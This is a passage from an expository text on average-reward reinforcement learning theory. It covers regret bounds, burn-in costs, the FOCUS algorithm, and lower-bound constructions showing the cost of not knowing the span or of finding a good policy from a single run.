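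A small experiment on a sailing problem is consistent with this. Feng and colleagues started Q-learning from the optimal values of a rough model with β = 0.3. This version earned more at first than Q-learning without those values, but it took the same number of samples to reach high rewards. The experiment used the model only to set the starting values and didn't delete any actions.

A model can also be useless even when it is wrong in very few places. Feng and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Jiang in which the rough model is wrong for only one state-action pair. This can happen in the earlier family with one planted action. A model without that action is right everywhere else, but the learner still has to test every pair to find the exception.

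### Learning while earning

A learner without a simulator acts in one continuous run, and its rewards count from the first step. Theorists measure its performance by the regret,

Regret(T) = (ρ* − r₁) + (ρ* − r₂) + … + (ρ* − r_T),

which compares the rewards from T steps with the optimal gain ρ*. In the worst case, the best possible regret for large T is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithms. Dividing by T gives an average loss of √(HSA/T) per step, which falls to ε after SAH/ε² steps. That is the same number as with a simulator.

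Most regret bounds also contain lower-order terms, which can dominate until T is large. The burn-in cost is the number of steps after which the bound is of order √(HSAT). A lower-order term f that doesn't depend on T gives a burn-in cost of about f²/(HSA), the value of T at which √(HSAT) equals f.

Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first efficient algorithm that reaches this rate without knowing H. Like many earlier methods, it is optimistic: it considers every MDP that is plausible given the data and follows the policy with the highest gain in any of them. It improves on those methods by estimating the bias from trips between states and using the estimates to rule out some of these MDPs. In the machine example, the average reward lost during a repair is the bias difference of 1.67 found earlier. The bias estimates improve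 as the learner makes more trips and its behavior gets closer to optimal.

The algorithm replaces the unknown span with T^(1/5), so its guarantee starts only at T = H⁵. Its regret bound is

√(HSAT) + H S^(5/2) A^(3/2) T^(9/20),

up to logarithms. The powers of T differ by only 1/20, so the first term takes extremely long to overtake the second. Zamir and colleagues give the burn-in cost as H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰. For H = 10, that is about 10³⁵ steps with three states and two actions, and 10¹¹⁰ in the running example.

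Boone and Zhang also tested their algorithm on river-swim, a standard problem in which the learner must move upstream to reach the largest reward. With five states and no prior knowledge, it did about as well as the older methods it was based on. Most of the regret came early, before the learner could estimate the bias. In a version with three states, they gave the algorithm the prior knowledge that each state's bias exceeds the previous one's by at least c, for values of c up to 2. This sharply reduced the early regret. Such knowledge is much more detailed than a bound on the span, since it also includes which states are better.

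### Capping the values

Zamir and colleagues reduced the burn-in with a simpler algorithm, FOCUS. It estimates an MDP from its data and adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. During value iteration, it caps every state's value at M above the lowest state's value, as in the earlier method that penalizes the span. It uses an effective horizon of T and recomputes its policy whenever the visit count of some state-action pair doubles.

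A learner that knows H can set M = 2H, which gives a regret of order

√(HSAT) + HS²A.

A learner that doesn't know H needs a cap M that becomes large enough as T grows. The lower-order term is at most MS²A, so FOCUS sets M = √(T/(S³A)), the largest cap that keeps this term within √(SAT). This cap reaches the order of H only when T reaches H²S³A. For smaller T, the learner may undervalue distant rewards.

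The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last two columns use S = 100, A = 10 and H = 10.

| | H known | H unknown | Known, example | Unknown, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-order term of FOCUS | HS²A | H²S³A | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Burn-in cost of FOCUS | HS³A | H²S³A | 10⁸ | 10⁹ |
| Lower bound on the lower-order term | HSA | H²SA | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |

Even a learner that knows H cannot avoid the HSA term, because it may have to find one useful action among about SA candidates, and that action may succeed only once in about H tries. Zamir and colleagues show that every algorithm has expected regret of at least T/4 on some problem with diameter at most D, for any T up to DSA/32.

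Knowing H matters most when transitions are deterministic. Given H, the regret of FOCUS is then of order HSA, or 10⁴ in the example, and beyond that it grows only logarithmically with T. Without H, its bound still contains a √(SAT) term.

### Two problems that look the same at first

The most surprising entry in the table is H²SA, because with a simulator not knowing the span has no comparable cost. Zamir and colleagues prove it with two MDPs that differ in a single transition. Both start in state 1, where the learner has two actions:

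- Staying earns 0.5 and keeps the process in state 1.
- Leaving earns nothing and reaches state 2 with probability 1/B.

In both MDPs, choosing to stay in state 2 earns 1. In the first MDP, this action keeps the process in state 2, so the best policy goes there and earns 1 per step forever. Getting there takes B unrewarded steps on average, so the span is B. In the second MDP, the same action returns the process to state 1. The best policy therefore stays in state 1 and earns 0.5 per step. Starting in state 2 earns only 0.5 more in total than starting in state 1, so the span is 1/2.

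A learner that knows the span is 1/2 can stay in state 1 from the start and have no regret. Without that knowledge, it has to reach state 2 to find out which MDP it is in, and each attempt in the second MDP adds 0.5 to its regret.

Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most √(HT) + H^1.5 on both MDPs, and take T = 10⁸ and B = 30,000. In the first MDP, this bound is 6.9 million. A learner that never reaches state 2 has a regret of at least 50 million, so the probability of never reaching it can be at most 14%. To reach state 2 with a probability of 86%, the learner must try to leave about 25,800 times on average. It behaves the same way in the second MDP until it reaches state 2, and there these attempts add about 12,900 to its regret. But H = 1/2 in the second MDP, so the bound is only 7,071, and the algorithm can't satisfy it on both.

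The contradiction disappears if the promise contains H² instead of H^1.5. For B = 30,000, H² is 900 million, which exceeds T. The promise then doesn't constrain the learner in the first MDP, so the learner can ignore state 2. The full proof covers every exponent that is at least 1 and less than 2. In that proof, the learner must also search about SA actions for the route to the better state, which adds the factor SA.

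A learner with a simulator can tell the two MDPs apart with one call for staying in state 2. It can query that state without reaching it first, so it doesn't need to spend thousands of steps searching.

The theorems prove a benefit from knowing H only when H is large compared with S. In the running example, the upper bound for a known span is 10⁶ and the lower bound for an unknown span is 10⁵, so the bounds don't establish whether knowing H helps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound without knowledge exceeds the upper bound with it once H exceeds S. For problems with a few states and actions, the lower-order term is of order H when H is known and H² when it isn't.

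### Finding a good policy by acting

If the learner must return an ε-optimal policy after a single run, even knowing H may not be enough. Tuynman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always do this in a number of steps polynomial in S, A and H.

Their hard problem works like a combination lock. In state 1, every action earns a reward of 1 and moves the learner to state 2 with a tiny probability p. To get back, the learner must choose the one correct action in each of S−1 unrewarded states in a row, and any mistake returns it to state 2. An optimal policy always chooses correctly, so it loses only S−1 steps each time it leaves state 1, and H is less than S. A deterministic policy that chooses wrongly in any of the unrewarded states never gets back to state 1, so its gain is zero.

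The learner starts in state 1 and learns nothing about the combination until its first fall. Tuynman and colleagues set p = 16ε/A^(S−1), so the expected number of steps needed is of order

A^(S−1)/ε.

With 20 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, the first fall takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps on average, although H is only about 19. With a simulator, 190 calls are enough to find the whole combination, because each of the ten actions in the 19 unrewarded states needs only one try.

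The diameter is also exponentially large in this problem, so the theorem doesn't rule out bounds that depend on D. Tuynman and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of SAD²/ε² + S²AD³ steps, and they leave open whether SAD/ε² is possible. When ε is small, Wang's 2026 bound for a single run, described in the last section, is at most on the order of SAD/ε².

The lock also shows that low regret doesn't imply a good policy. Before the first fall, the learner earns the maximum reward at every step, so its regret is zero, but it hasn't learned which actions to take in the other states.

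In problems that restart after a fixed number of steps, if the learner's average loss per episode is small, a policy picked at random from those it has used is probably good. The same is not true of average-reward problems, because a policy's gain is its average reward per step over an unlimited run, and the learner follows each policy for only a limited time.

Tuynman and colleagues illustrate this with two policies in a process that changes slowly. Suppose the process leaves its starting state with probability 0.001 per step and returns with probability 0.0005. One policy earns 1 per step at first, but its expected reward per step gradually falls to 1/3. The other earns nothing at first, but its expected reward per step gradually rises to 2/3, the optimal gain. The first policy has negative regret for about 1,060 steps, and its total reward stays above the second's for about 2,600 steps,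 although its gain is lower by 1/3. Smaller transition probabilities can make this period arbitrarily long without changing S or A. Turning low regret into a good policy would therefore require knowing how long such a period can last.
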